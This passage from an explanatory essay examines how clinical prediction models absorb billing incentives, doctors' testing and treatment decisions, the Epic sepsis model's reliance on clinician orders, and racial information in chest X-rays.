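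The incentive is most direct in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare run by private insurers, which covers 55% of those eligible. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, adjusted by a risk score, and the insurer keeps what it doesn't spend. Enache and Rose (2026), in *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment*, describe the formula. It is a linear regression whose inputs are the member's demographic details and 115 groups of health conditions, each marked as present or absent. In outline,

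risk score = *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where each *x* is 1 if the item applies and 0 if it doesn't, and each *b* is the extra spending that Medicare associates with it. Because every *b* is positive, adding a condition never lowers the payment. Some conditions come in grades, such as diabetes with and without complications. The insurer receives payment for only one grade, and the graver ones pay more.

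KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) describes a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, for whom the insurer receives $10,943 a year. If the insurer reviews his medical records and adds a diagnosis of morbid obesity, it receives $12,911, or 18% more. The diagnosis may be correct, but a doctor in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service, would have had little reason to record it.

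### How large is the difference?

*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) estimated that members of private Medicare plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. *Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) used death rates to check the codes. If a plan's members look sicker in its records but don't die at a correspondingly higher rate, the plan is probably coding more. In 2014 data, the paper found average inflation of 8.4%, ranging from 1.1% to 22.2% among the 20 largest contracts.

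The most prominent current estimate comes from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress. Its report *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that coding will make risk scores in Medicare Advantage about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare, down from 14% in 2024. The decline is largely due to a revised formula, phased in between 2024 and 2026, that limits the effect of differences in coding. The law also requires the government to cut all Medicare Advantage scores by at least 5.9% to compensate for coding, which leaves them about 4% too high, at a cost of $22 billion.

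In *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which defends the programme, Buck (2026) argues that the commission exaggerates the difference. She cites an analysis by staff of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, which puts it at only 1.5% to 2%. KFF points out that the agency's figure is an estimate for 2022, calculated as if the revised formula had already applied. Coding intensity tends to grow each year, so an estimate of 2% for 2022 is compatible with one of 4% for 2026.

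A more serious weakness is that nobody observes the correct codes. MedPAC's method compares people of the same age and sex in similar circumstances and attributes all of the remaining difference to coding. But members of private plans might really be sicker, a limitation that MedPAC (2026) listed in a June presentation. Enache and Rose note that traditional Medicare records too few diagnoses, which makes private plans look worse by comparison. MedPAC says it often can't tell thorough documentation from fraud in the data. In January 2026, Kaiser Permanente agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $556 million over claims that it had pressed doctors to add false diagnoses, California Insider reported.

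### Software that looks for codes

Insurers can review medical records after a visit and submit diagnoses that the doctor's claim left out. KFF reports that they sometimes use AI tools for this. Codes added through these chart reviews raised the payment for one in six members. Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropy that funds health policy work, cites a MedPAC finding that chart reviews and health questionnaires together account for about half of the extra coding.

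In *The Game(ing) isn't Over* (2026), Correa and Patil expect the practice to adapt to the revised formula. Companies already sell AI software, coding manuals and training designed for it.

From 2027, the government will ignore chart-review diagnoses that the insurer can't link to a particular visit, except for members who have changed insurer (CMS, *CY 2027 Rate Announcement*). Fiedler (2026) cites an estimate that these unlinked diagnoses raised risk scores by 1.8% in 2021. But they made up only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022, according to KFF, and insurers may find ways to link more of them to visits.

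### What inflated codes would do to a model

The payment formula is itself a prediction model, and diagnoses are coded differently in its training data than in the data it is used on. CMS fits it to traditional Medicare and applies it to private plans, which record more diagnoses, so its predictions come out too high. In this case, the plans that submit the diagnoses are exploiting the model, and it is trained to predict spending rather than illness.

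A more powerful model would not necessarily avoid the problem. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere built Franklin, a machine-learning model that would replace the current formula but use the same kind of diagnosis codes. Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, reports that Franklin explained 44% of the variation in people's costs, compared with 15% for the current formula. Daniel Shenfeld, who led the study, said Franklin was not totally immune to gaming. It learned how codes relate to costs from traditional Medicare data, so its accuracy there doesn't show how well it would perform once insurers changed their coding in response to it.

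The same thing could happen to a model that predicts illness, as a hypothetical example with 10,000 pneumonia patients shows. The change in coding is close to the one Crespin and colleagues observed, but the death rates are invented. At first, the hospital gives the code for respiratory failure only to severely ill patients. Later, it also gives the code to moderately ill patients.

| Patients | Number | Risk of death | Code at first | Code later |
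|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 900 | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Moderately ill | 800 | 5% | No | Yes |
| Mildly ill | 8,300 | 2% | No | No |

A model trained on the early records learns that patients with the code have a 20% risk of death and those without it 2.3%. When coding expands, the model assigns the 20% risk to 1,700 people instead of 900 and predicts 528 deaths, but only 386 patients die, just as before. Retraining on the later records corrects the total by lowering the predicted risk for coded patients to 12.9%. If a hospital that still codes sparingly adopts the retrained model, the model will underestimate risk there, predicting 116 deaths among the hospital's 900 severely ill patients when 180 will die.

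This is plausible for this code, because acute respiratory failure was among the most important inputs in two of the models that Ramadan and colleagues trained. However, they used records from a different hospital and did not study upcoding.

Inflated codes cause a different problem when they are used as labels. Suppose two insurers each have a disease rate of 20% among their members, and both record every case, but one also adds the code to 5% of its members who don't have the disease. A model that can identify the insurer will fit the records best by predicting 25% for that insurer's members and 20% for the other's. If a clinic has few places and offers them to the patients with the highest scores, members of the insurer that codes more will be offered places first. This is the same fault as in the example of unequal testing, except that the error comes from extra diagnoses rather than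 missing ones.

More codes can also make a label more accurate. If the additional 5% had the disease, the other insurer's records would be missing those diagnoses. Much illness goes unrecorded, as with anaemia in UK Biobank, so some of the diagnoses that chart reviewers find are probably real.

Software that finds codes could make the problem harder to see. Its output becomes part of the insurer's records, and a model later trained on those records will partly learn what the software tended to find. CMS avoids this by fitting its own formula only to claims from traditional Medicare. Researchers who use private plans' data can exclude codes from chart reviews where the records identify them, as KFF did when it counted them. A diagnosis that software suggested and a doctor then entered in the ordinary way would be harder to exclude.

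The idea that a diagnostic model could gain accuracy by exploiting overbilling is an inference from how models learn. There is good evidence that payment affects which codes are recorded and that models rely on codes, but neither the research on leakage nor the work on Medicare payment documents a model that gained accuracy this way. Testing the idea directly requires records with the false diagnoses marked, and Enache and Rose say that no such data existed before they created a simulated set. Their software starts from the conditions that older Americans reported in a national survey, which depend less on billing, and lets the user add or remove diagnoses. A researcher could train a diagnostic model on the altered records and test it against the originals, although the result would depend on how closely the simulated changes matched what insurers and hospitals do.

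## What do models learn from who was tested and treated?

Test results and outcomes, like bills and diagnosis codes, depend on doctors' decisions. A blood result exists because somebody ordered the test, and a patient's survival depends partly on treatment. A model trained on such data can therefore learn from these decisions even if its developers don't give it billing data or diagnosis codes.

### The order and the result

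In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) measured how well the decision to order a test predicts survival, whatever the result. They used the records of 669,452 patients who visited two Boston hospitals in one year to predict who would be alive three years later. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests (86%), having had the test was associated with survival, after accounting for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were usually less likely to survive. The exceptions were 22 tests, including several for cholesterol, that doctors typically ordered at routine check-ups.

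The timing of a test also matters, as with the white blood cell count, which often rises with infection. Among patients whose count was normal at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among those tested at 4 p.m., even when their count was low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Patients tested early in the morning were more likely to be inpatients than those tested in the afternoon, but this explained only part of the difference in survival.

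Agniel and colleagues then compared two simple models of survival for each test, one using the result and the other using the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient's last test of the same kind. For 174 tests, at least one of the models improved on predictions from age, sex and race, and timing predicted survival better than the result for 118 of these (68%). Much of the advantage came from the interval between tests. When the researchers ignored earlier tests, the best single predictor was a feature of the result for 126 tests and a feature of the timing for 118. Each model used only one kind of test, so the comparison doesn't show how much timing would add to a model that already had dozens of results.

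### Why asthma seemed to protect patients from pneumonia

Treatment can mislead a model more seriously, because it changes the outcome the model learns to predict. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

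Asthma patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. The labels were correct, unlike those in the examples of spending and missed diagnoses. But the model estimated the risk of death with the care these patients usually received, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know the risk without it.

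Suppose that 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if they stayed at home and 5% would die if they received intensive care, compared with 11% of other pneumonia patients. If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, the records show a risk of 5%, and a model that predicts 5% is perfectly calibrated. A hospital that used this prediction to send asthma patients home would quadruple their deaths. It could not have foreseen this from its own records, because they included no asthma patients who had stayed at home.

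The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks for use on patients. It had learned the same pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They could also have corrected the networks, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns of this kind that nobody could see.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that is both accurate and readable. In outline, it calculates

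risk score = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ),

where each *x* is an input, such as age or temperature, and each *f* is a curve that a doctor can inspect. The model also has a few terms for pairs of inputs. The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so a curve that lies below zero lowers the predicted risk. The model's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and it had learned that asthma lowers risk. It had also learned this about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

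A developer can remove such a term or redraw its curve. Removing asthma alone may not be enough, since wheezing and chronic lung disease are also inputs and could partly substitute for it. The same model gave a lower risk to patients with no measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy.

### The Epic sepsis model

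Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is hard to recognise early. Prompt treatment saves lives, so hospitals want software that can warn them. The most widely studied example comes from Epic Systems, whose medical record software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, was a logistic regression that scored each hospital patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Its inputs included whether the patient had received antibiotics.

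Its label also depended on what doctors did. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped evaluate the model there, objects that Epic had in effect trained it to predict the cases that clinicians noticed, when they noticed them, even though clinicians miss some.

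In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, testing it on patients from a hospital that had not supplied training data. They used a definition of sepsis closer to official criteria and counted only scores from before patients met that definition. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%) while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

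Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, also quotes the company as saying that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. The threshold was within Epic's recommended range. A higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have improved the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. The 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, are a better argument, because a warning system is meant to find people whom doctors have overlooked.

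Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers took the earliest of these orders as a sign that staff suspected sepsis, and measured the model's performance with and without the predictions it made after that order.

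| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before sepsis criteria and any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model was no better than guessing. About 5% of the patients it picked out had sepsis, the same share as in a group chosen at random. Blood cultures made the largest difference of any single order. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers counted only predictions made before a culture, compared with 0.61 for those made before fluids. Doctors tend to order a culture when they strongly suspect an infection, so it reflects their judgement more than other orders do.

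Early prediction is also harder, so reliance on doctors' orders does not explain the whole decline. The typical sepsis patient had only 22 orders on record when the first sign of treatment appeared, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no orders from the current stay. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUROC of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The 0.09 drop in the model without orders suggests that much of the 0.15 drop in Epic's model came from having to predict earlier, with less information. The remaining 0.06 is consistent with Epic's model relying on doctors' behaviour, although the two models also differed in other ways.

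In response to this study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations using the model had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Both results could be accurate for the hospitals where they were measured. An alert that only repeats one doctor's suspicion may still speed up treatment if it reaches a nurse or pharmacist who can act on it, but the benefit would then come from better communication rather than earlier detection.

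### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. The new model's range fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the study counted only predictions made before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis. Among the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such sign, depending on the health system.

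*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* provides good evidence that the new version of Epic's model does more than repeat doctors' suspicions, even though its inputs still include medications and procedures. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

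The new model's label still depends on treatment. It uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis. Researchers usually apply it to records by looking for organ damage together with a suspected infection, which means that doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their test therefore left out any patient with sepsis whom doctors never treated. Alerts could also prompt doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that make a patient count as a case, which would make the model look more accurate. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals introduced the new version, so a large effect of this kind is less likely.

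The recorded start of sepsis can also come after the point at which a warning would help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Clinicians reading a prepared case may think of sepsis sooner than staff on a busy ward, but a model that predicts the label a few hours ahead could still flag sepsis later than an attentive doctor would.

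### When one group gets fewer tests

A patient whom nobody tests can end up in the training data as healthy. The hypothetical hospital with two equally ill groups showed how this misleads a model when doctors test one group less. Chang and colleagues call any difference in testing rates between groups disparate censorship, because the true outcome is hidden more often in one group than in the other. They reserve the word undertesting for a difference between patients at the same risk. In symbols, group B is undertested at risk *r* if

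P(tested | B, *r*) < P(tested | A, *r*).

Doctors may have good reason to test a healthier group less often, and testing two groups at the same rate may still treat them unequally if one is sicker.

Undertesting does not always make a model less accurate for one group than for another. Chang and colleagues proved that no gap arises if the groups have the same distribution of inputs and the same risk for any given inputs. The model then can't tell the groups apart, although it may underestimate risk for everyone. In their simulations where the inputs differed between groups, undertesting the higher-risk group produced a large gap in AUROC, while undertesting the lower-risk group produced a gap of at most 0.01 because it hid fewer cases.

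A gap can also arise when the same disease looks different in two groups. For example, women having a heart attack may have different symptoms from men. If doctors choose whom to test based on typical male symptoms, they will miss some women at high risk, and the model will learn to rank those women too low. These results concern ranking, and the proofs assume that the inputs fully determine who is ill. A model can rank patients correctly within a group and still underestimate the risk for all of them, so a small gap in AUROC does not rule out harm.

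Chang and colleagues compared testing in 337,630 admissions of White patients and 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database. Black patients were significantly less likely to have blood counts, basic metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays and several other tests. This is disparate censorship, but it doesn't prove undertesting, because the two groups may have come to the hospital with different illnesses.

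*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White adults in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals, matched by age, sex, main complaint and triage score, a rating of how urgent a case seems. Matching rules out some innocent explanations for a difference in testing, but it may also hide part of the problem. Staff assign the triage score, and if they underestimate how ill Black patients are, matching on the score will treat that error as a real difference in need.

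*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) proposes a way to train a model on untested patients without assuming that they are all healthy. The method first trains the model on tested patients and uses it to estimate how likely each untested patient is to be ill. These probabilities replace the default label of "healthy". The method then retrains the model on everyone, with a correction for bias in who was tested, and repeats the estimation and retraining until the estimates stabilize.

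In the hypothetical hospital, 100 of the 500 tested patients in group B were ill. Each untested patient in B would get a label of 0.2 instead of 0, and the group's predicted risk would rise from 10% to the correct 20%. This works because doctors there chose whom to test at random. If they had picked patients who looked ill in ways the record does not capture, the untested patients would be healthier than the tested ones. The estimate would then be too high, and the record would not contain the information needed to correct it.

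### A contest that rewarded the calendar

Researchers can add a similar distortion when they choose whom to include in a dataset. In 2026, a prediction contest asked entrants to use overnight sleep recordings to identify people who would later develop cognitive impairment. In *Clinical Machine Learning Can Perform Well by Learning the Dataset*, Williams ignored the contents of the recordings and ranked people by recording date, treating later recordings at each hospital as higher risk. This method achieved an age-adjusted AUROC of 0.751 on the contest's hidden validation data, compared with 0.752 for the best official entry.

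The recording date predicted impairment because of how the organisers chose healthy participants. They counted a person as unimpaired only after at least 2,192 days (about six years) of follow-up. Someone recorded three years ago could therefore enter the dataset as a case but not as a healthy participant, so recent recordings came disproportionately from people who became impaired. When Williams removed the timing difference created by this rule, the date's AUROC fell from 0.690 to 0.527.

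The near tie means that the score alone is not evidence that a model found signs of future impairment in the recordings, though it does not prove that the best entry used dates. Williams also trained neural networks on the raw brain-wave and eye-movement signals. They scored 0.683 to 0.701 when tested across hospitals but only 0.501 to 0.556 on the hidden data, where the date was still predictive.

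### When is a doctor's suspicion useful to a model?

Agniel and colleagues argue that the traces of doctors' decisions contain useful information and shouldn't be treated as noise. A blood test ordered at 4 a.m. reflects what the doctor learned by examining the patient and from experience with similar cases, much of which doesn't appear elsewhere in the record. Discarding this information can make predictions worse. The best model used both the results and the timing for 127 (60%) of the 210 tests for which they could compare two consecutive measurements.

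Using this information is fairly safe when the prediction won't change the patient's care. A researcher comparing two drugs may only need to know how ill the patients in each group were, and an insurer may only want to forecast deaths. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, accepts the pneumonia model for insurance on these grounds, even though it predicts a lower risk for patients with asthma. These patients do die less often under current care, and the insurer won't use the prediction to decide whom to send home.

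A prediction based on a doctor's order is of little use to that doctor. *Behind the paper*, a commentary on the study of first-day charges, gives the example of a model that learns to predict heart attacks from orders for troponin tests. The same prediction might help a colleague who has not seen the patient, as long as the colleague doesn't mistake it for an independent opinion.

Even a harmless use depends on doctors behaving as they did in the training data. If a hospital moved its routine blood tests from 8 a.m. to 4 a.m., a model that had learned to associate early tests with danger would predict a higher risk for patients who were no sicker than before. Developers can't always prevent this by hiding which tests are missing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used a separate model to fill in results for tests that patients had not had. Some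 information about the pattern of testing remained available to the prediction model, so the paper also measured how much that information contributed.

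## Can a model tell a patient's race, and does it use it to diagnose?

Even when a model isn't given a patient's race, its other inputs, such as the insurance claims in Optum's model, can reflect it. An X-ray seems less likely to reflect race, because it shows the patient's body rather than the decisions of doctors and insurers. Radiologists have generally believed that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Judy Gichoya of Emory University's radiology department says in a 2022 article from the university that radiologists don't know a patient's race when they look for a tumour or a fracture, and don't need to.

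A neural network that can detect race in a scan could use it as a shortcut wherever the labels differ by race. There is strong evidence that networks can detect race. The evidence that they use it to diagnose is weaker, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

### Race in X-rays and other scans

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict from chest X-rays whether patients had reported their race as Asian, Black or White. They used about 680,000 images from three collections, which were MIMIC-CXR, from the Boston hospital that also supplied MIMIC-IV; CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital; and one from Emory. On new patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, the AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99, depending on the group and the hospital. It was still 0.91 to 0.98 when each network was tested on the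 other two collections, so the networks had not simply learned patterns specific to one hospital. Other networks could tell Black from White patients in chest CT scans (0.87 to 0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

The researchers then tested whether the network could be inferring race from differences in body build or disease. Body mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and disease labels reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Among patients with no recorded disease, the network predicted race about as well as it did among all patients.

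The researchers could not trace the information about race to one part of the image. The networks still predicted race after the researchers dimmed the bones, and even after they filtered out so much detail that the radiologists on the team could not tell the picture was an X-ray. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, divided each X-ray into nine squares. A network could still distinguish White patients from the rest with an AUROC of 0.90 or 0.91 when any one square was blanked out. A network given only one square from the top or middle row reached 0.81 to 0.88.

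These tests rule out simple explanations better than complicated ones. For example, body mass index is a single number, whereas an X-ray shows the shape of the whole chest. One result also suggests that disease plays some part. When Gichoya and colleagues trained a network on MIMIC-CXR images with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUROC was only 0.75. They do not explain the drop in their discussion, and it might also come from having fewer training images. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached only 0.66 on 1,296 X-rays, and Gichoya and colleagues suggest that this conflicting result came from how that team trained its network.

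### Confounders that can stand in for race

Race is a social category, so a model that predicts it from an X-ray must be detecting something physical or procedural. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that the settings for taking and processing an X-ray influence a network's predictions of race. Gichoya and colleagues had doubted that the way hospitals take X-rays was the explanation, because all patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert had gone through the same locations and processes, "presumably independently of race". But two patients can pass through the same department and still get different kinds of X-ray, for example if one can stand in front of the machine and the other is too ill to leave bed. If one racial group is X-rayed in bed more often, the type of X-ray becomes a proxy for race. That proxy would be a trace of past care,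 much like the hour of a blood test.

Researchers call a difference of this kind a confounder. *Not So Black and White* (Bachina, Garin and colleagues, 2023) argues that confounders underlie the prediction of race from chest X-rays. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect with ultrasound videos of the heart. A network trained on 99,909 videos from Stanford predicted sex well at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles (AUROC 0.85), but predicted race less well (AUROC 0.63 to 0.71).

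Duffy and colleagues then varied how closely race was associated with sex in the training sets, from half of the White patients and half of the others being men to all the White patients being men and all the others women. They did the same with age. As the association grew stronger, the AUROC for race rose from 0.53 to 0.85, about the same as the network achieved when it predicted age or sex directly. The network had learned to detect age or sex, even though it was trained to predict race. In real data, the confounders include illnesses, and a patient's other diagnoses alone could distinguish White patients from the rest with an AUROC of 0.62.

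The heart-scan experiment shows that a network can score well at predicting race without detecting anything specific to it. It does not refute the much higher figures that Gichoya and colleagues reported for chest X-rays, which may contain more information about race than heart scans do. Age and sex cannot explain those figures, which barely changed when the researchers analyzed men and women, or different age groups, separately.

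### Insurance and clinical notes

Scans also contain some information about patients' finances. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2025) trained networks to tell whether patients had public or private insurance. They used 41,571 images from MIMIC-CXR and 10,220 from CheXpert, all from patients under 65 and with no recorded abnormality or medical device. The best networks had AUROCs of 0.667 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.676 on CheXpert. Race explains little of the signal, since age, race and sex together predicted insurance with an AUROC of only 0.59, and a network trained on White patients alone did about as well as one trained on everyone.

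The signal is weak, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it comes from subtle traces of equipment, clinical surroundings and patients' routes through care. It could also come from undetected illness. The researchers counted Medicare as public insurance, and people under 65 usually qualify for Medicare through disability, so some of these patients may have had chronic illnesses that changed the X-ray in ways the radiologist did not report. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether this information affects diagnoses.

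Clinical notes can reveal race too. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam and colleagues (2022) removed explicit indications of race from notes. Models could still identify patients' self-reported race, but human experts could not do so accurately. In a simulation, models trained on the edited notes still reproduced existing bias in treatment decisions.

### How a probe works

Most of these results come from networks trained to predict race or insurance. A diagnostic network, trained only to detect disease, might ignore race altogether. To find out, researchers use a probe, a small classifier that tests what information a network's internal features contain.

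A diagnostic network converts an X-ray into a list of numbers, the features, and its final layer combines them into a prediction. DenseNet-121, a common choice for X-rays, has 1,024 features. In outline,

disease score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*h*₁₀₂₄,

where each *h* is a feature and each *w* is a weight that the network learned in training. To build a probe, researchers remove the final layer, freeze the rest of the network and train a new layer to predict race from the same features:

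race score = *v*₁*h*₁ + *v*₂*h*₂ + … + *v*₁₀₂₄*h*₁₀₂₄.

If the new layer predicts race well in patients it was not trained on, the features contain information about race. Banerjee and colleagues ran this test on a network trained to detect disease in MIMIC-CXR. The new layer's AUROC was 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients. They thought such networks probably pick up cues about race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

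The second half of that statement does not follow from the result. The probe finds the weights *v*, but the diagnosis depends on the weights *w*. Suppose a network has only two features, with these values:

| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ill, group B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy, group A | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Healthy, group B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

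Suppose a network's final layer adds two features, and the sum separates the ill from the healthy. A probe can subtract the second feature from the first and identify every patient's group. But ill patients have the same disease score in both groups, so the group has no effect on the diagnosis. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make this argument using colours and shapes in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, and conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses the information.

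They also tested how well a probe could predict race from networks that had no opportunity to learn about it. The table gives the AUROCs for race on CheXpert.

| Network | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
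| Not trained at all (random weights) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The network trained on photographs had no X-rays in its training data, yet a probe could predict race from its features about as well as from the disease network's. The two networks also gave very similar results on MIMIC-CXR, the collection that Banerjee and colleagues used. Most of the information about race that the probe found must therefore have been in the X-rays already and remained in the features. Training a network to detect disease did not noticeably add to it.

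### Encoding, correlation and use

A probe can show that a network encodes race, meaning that its features contain information about race. A separate claim is that encoding correlates with unequal errors, so that networks with more information about race have larger gaps in error between racial groups. The claim that a network uses race is causal, and it means that the diagnosis would change if the information about race changed while the signs of disease stayed the same.

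A model that encodes a patient's race could use it to diagnose. This is more plausible if the encoding correlates with unequal errors between groups, but that correlation does not prove that the model uses race. Unequal errors alone do not prove it either, because one group may have illnesses that are harder to detect. A model could also use race without making more errors in either group, if race helped it correct for some other difference between them.

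### Which ill patients do the models call healthy?

The concern about diagnosis comes largely from Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, on CheXpert, on a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. The networks received only the images. One of the labels was "no finding", which means that the radiologist's report mentioned none of the listed diseases. For each group of patients, the researchers calculated

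underdiagnosis rate = P(model predicts "no finding" | patient is ill, group).

A fairness gap is the difference between two groups in an error rate like this. In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection for which race and insurance data were available, the rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients, women, people under 20 and those on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. The NIH collection was an exception, with higher rates for men and people over 80, but the estimate for the oldest group was based on only 37 X-rays labelled "no finding".

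Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that these differences between groups aren't just noise. If the networks were only less reliable for some groups, they would make more errors of both kinds in those groups. Instead, in the groups where they more often called ill patients healthy, they less often called healthy patients ill. This is good evidence against random error, but it doesn't identify the cause. The same pattern appears whenever one group's "no finding" scores are slightly higher than another's and both groups have the same threshold. The scores could be higher because the networks use race, or because the group's disease is milder or less visible.

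### The dispute over the cause

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied that biases in the data make such gaps hard to interpret. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random, so the test data had the same imbalances and labelling errors as the training data. Differences in age and disease, the way patients entered the collection, and labelling errors could all contribute to a gap.

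Differences in the mix of diseases can cause this even if the model doesn't use race. In Glocker and colleagues' counts, pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) appears in 38% of the abnormal MIMIC-CXR images of White patients but only 27% of those of Black patients. It also seems to be relatively easy to detect, since Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found it less often among underdiagnosed patients than among ill patients in general. If a network missed 10% of X-rays with an effusion and 30% of other abnormal X-rays, regardless of race, it would miss about 22% of abnormal X-rays from White patients and 25% of those from Black patients.

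Glocker and colleagues tested how much such differences matter. They drew new test sets from the same X-rays so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease. The table shows how often the networks made the error that could delay treatment, before and after rebalancing.

| Error and collection | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
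| Ill patient called "no finding", CheXpert | 20% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| Ill patient called "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | 19% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
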